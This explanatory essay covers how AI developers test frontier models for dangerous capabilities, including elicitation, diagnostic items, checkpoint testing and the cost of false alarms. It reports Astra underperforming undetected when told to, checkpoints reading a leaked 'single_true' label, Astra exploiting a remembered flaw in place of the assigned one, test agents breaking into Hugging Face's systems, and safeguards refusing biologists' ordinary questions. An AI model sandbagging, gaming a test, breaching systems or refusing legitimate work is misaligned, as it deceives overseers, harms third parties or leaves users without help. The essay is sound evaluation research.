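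Repeating each task is the simplest addition to an average score, and it is practical for short tasks. Twenty attempts at each of 100 tasks means 2,000 runs. It can be impractical for long tasks. Repeating the 41-hour browser test 20 times, one after another, would take more than a month. Repetition also needs a reliable way to recognise success, and it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

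Diagnostic items can show whether success depends on recall. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it remembered from training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra did much better than Sol on this version, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

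The model couldn't have recalled these two flaws, so this is strong evidence that the ability extends to new cases. But such test items are expensive to make and quickly go out of date, since each becomes public or enters later training data. They can also give away their answers. In a retired biology test, the model had to decide which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some checkpoints worked out from a label in the test software, which included "single_true", that only one would.

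OpenAI discovered that leak by reading the models' transcripts, which is a good reason to collect models' written working. Working can reveal a memorised answer, a shortcut or a small slip near the end of a sound attempt. Reading it takes expert time, though another model can do some of the sorting. The main weakness of this method is that a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and that Astra could avoid detection when researchers instructed it to underperform without getting caught.

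Testing successive checkpoints shows how accuracy changes during training, which a single test of the finished model can't show. Google tests versions of a model after each round of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, to see whether its abilities have changed enough to need a full assessment. Repeated tests can give early warning, and they can catch an ability that later fades, as copying did in Singh and colleagues' networks. They also take more work, and in 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because frequent assessments left too little time for thorough testing. If checkpoints are far apart, a sudden change between them will still look gradual.

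All of these tests depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, cover it in their policies. Better prompts, tools and more computing time can all raise a score, so OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. A model may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's framework then calls for either elicitation that overcomes this or a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored.

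Further training is usually the strongest form of elicitation. It can remove a model's tendency to refuse, or give it practice at a type of task that was rare in its earlier training. OpenAI tested the ordinary version of Astra alongside versions trained to be helpful without refusing, and reported the better result when they differed. On one protein test, where a perfect score is 1, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the unrestricted version 0.35, so testing only the unrestricted version would have slightly underestimated Astra's capability.

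Extra training can also create the ability it is meant to reveal. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 until it was almost perfect on the sizes of multiplication problem it had practised, but nobody would say it had been able to do them all along. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how much training was needed to reach it. A model that rises from 8 to 80 percent after 50 examples probably had most of the ability already, whereas one that needs a million examples probably learned it from them. This distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, though. Anyone could then do the same training, so the decision depends more on whether an attacker could afford it.

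Elicitation is itself risky because it requires the developer to build a more dangerous version of the model and then encourage it to do dangerous things. In 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

### Whether the mechanism matters

According to one view, only what people can get a model to achieve should count. A cyberattack does its victim just as much harm if the model used a heuristic. When Astra exploited an old flaw it remembered instead of the one it was given, the test no longer measured skill on unfamiliar problems, but the attack would still work on any computer that hadn't installed the fix. The thresholds follow this view, since they describe outcomes regardless of how the model reaches them. Under this view, nobody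 can dismiss a demonstrated danger by arguing that the model doesn't "really" understand what it is doing.

The other view is that the mechanism matters too, because tests cover only a few of the cases that a threshold covers. A model that only recalls known flaws is no threat to a computer whose owner has installed the fixes, while one with a general method for finding flaws threatens even software that nobody has written yet. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires attacks on "many" systems through previously unknown flaws, so although the threshold is about outcomes, deciding whether a model meets it involves judging how far the model's ability extends.

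The mechanism can also matter for predicting future gains. Bai and colleagues' failed multiplication network did not improve with longer training, but a network of the same size succeeded when they trained it differently. Nothing in the failed network's curve indicated that different training would work, though its errors in the middle digits did suggest what was missing.

I think the first view is right about establishing that a model has a dangerous capability, and the second about ruling one out. If a model breaks into a well-protected browser, its developer doesn't need to know how it did so before strengthening the safeguards. Ruling the capability out requires a claim about untested tasks, users and tools, which the average score on the tested tasks can't support on its own. Evidence that a model's successes come only from recall, for instance, would help explain why it should fail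 elsewhere.

In practice, this evidence will mostly come from diagnostic items and patterns of errors. Researchers have traced mechanisms in some detail in small networks that do arithmetic, but they can't yet trace them in a model that spends 41 hours attacking a browser. A developer who cites a mechanism as reassurance should therefore have to show that it accounts for nearly all of the model's successes. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, for example, explained most of the arithmetic they studied, but a dangerous ability could lie in what such an explanation leaves out.

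### False alarms and missed capabilities

A developer can mistakenly treat a harmless model as dangerous or miss a real danger. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so missing a dangerous capability could be disastrous. False alarms delay useful models and block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some users, including people defending computer systems and people whose work had no obvious connection with security.

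If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a missed capability, it makes sense to add safeguards when the probability that the model has the capability is greater than

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the required probability is about 2 percent. A developer who waited until the capability was more likely than not would wait far too long. The calculation assumes that the safeguards would prevent all the harm. If they would prevent only half of it, *M* should include only that half, and the required probability roughly doubles.

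The same trade-off applies when a developer combines several tests. Suppose each of four tests flags 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to trigger safeguards, the developer catches 99 percent of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for 34 percent of safe ones. If three flags are required, false alarms fall to 0.4 percent, but the developer catches only 65 percent of dangerous models. The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because weak elicitation or a tendency to refuse would lower all four scores together. The one-flag rule would then miss more dangerous models.

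A developer can tighten safeguards before it knows whether a model has a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, the precautions would only have delayed some work by a few weeks.

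The drawbacks of a precaution grow the longer it stays in place. OpenAI still treats Astra as High in biology, although it thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have been too easy to be informative, and says that laboratory studies with real users might change its conclusion. Until it has those results, the model will refuse to answer some biologists' ordinary questions, even though the restriction may be unnecessary.
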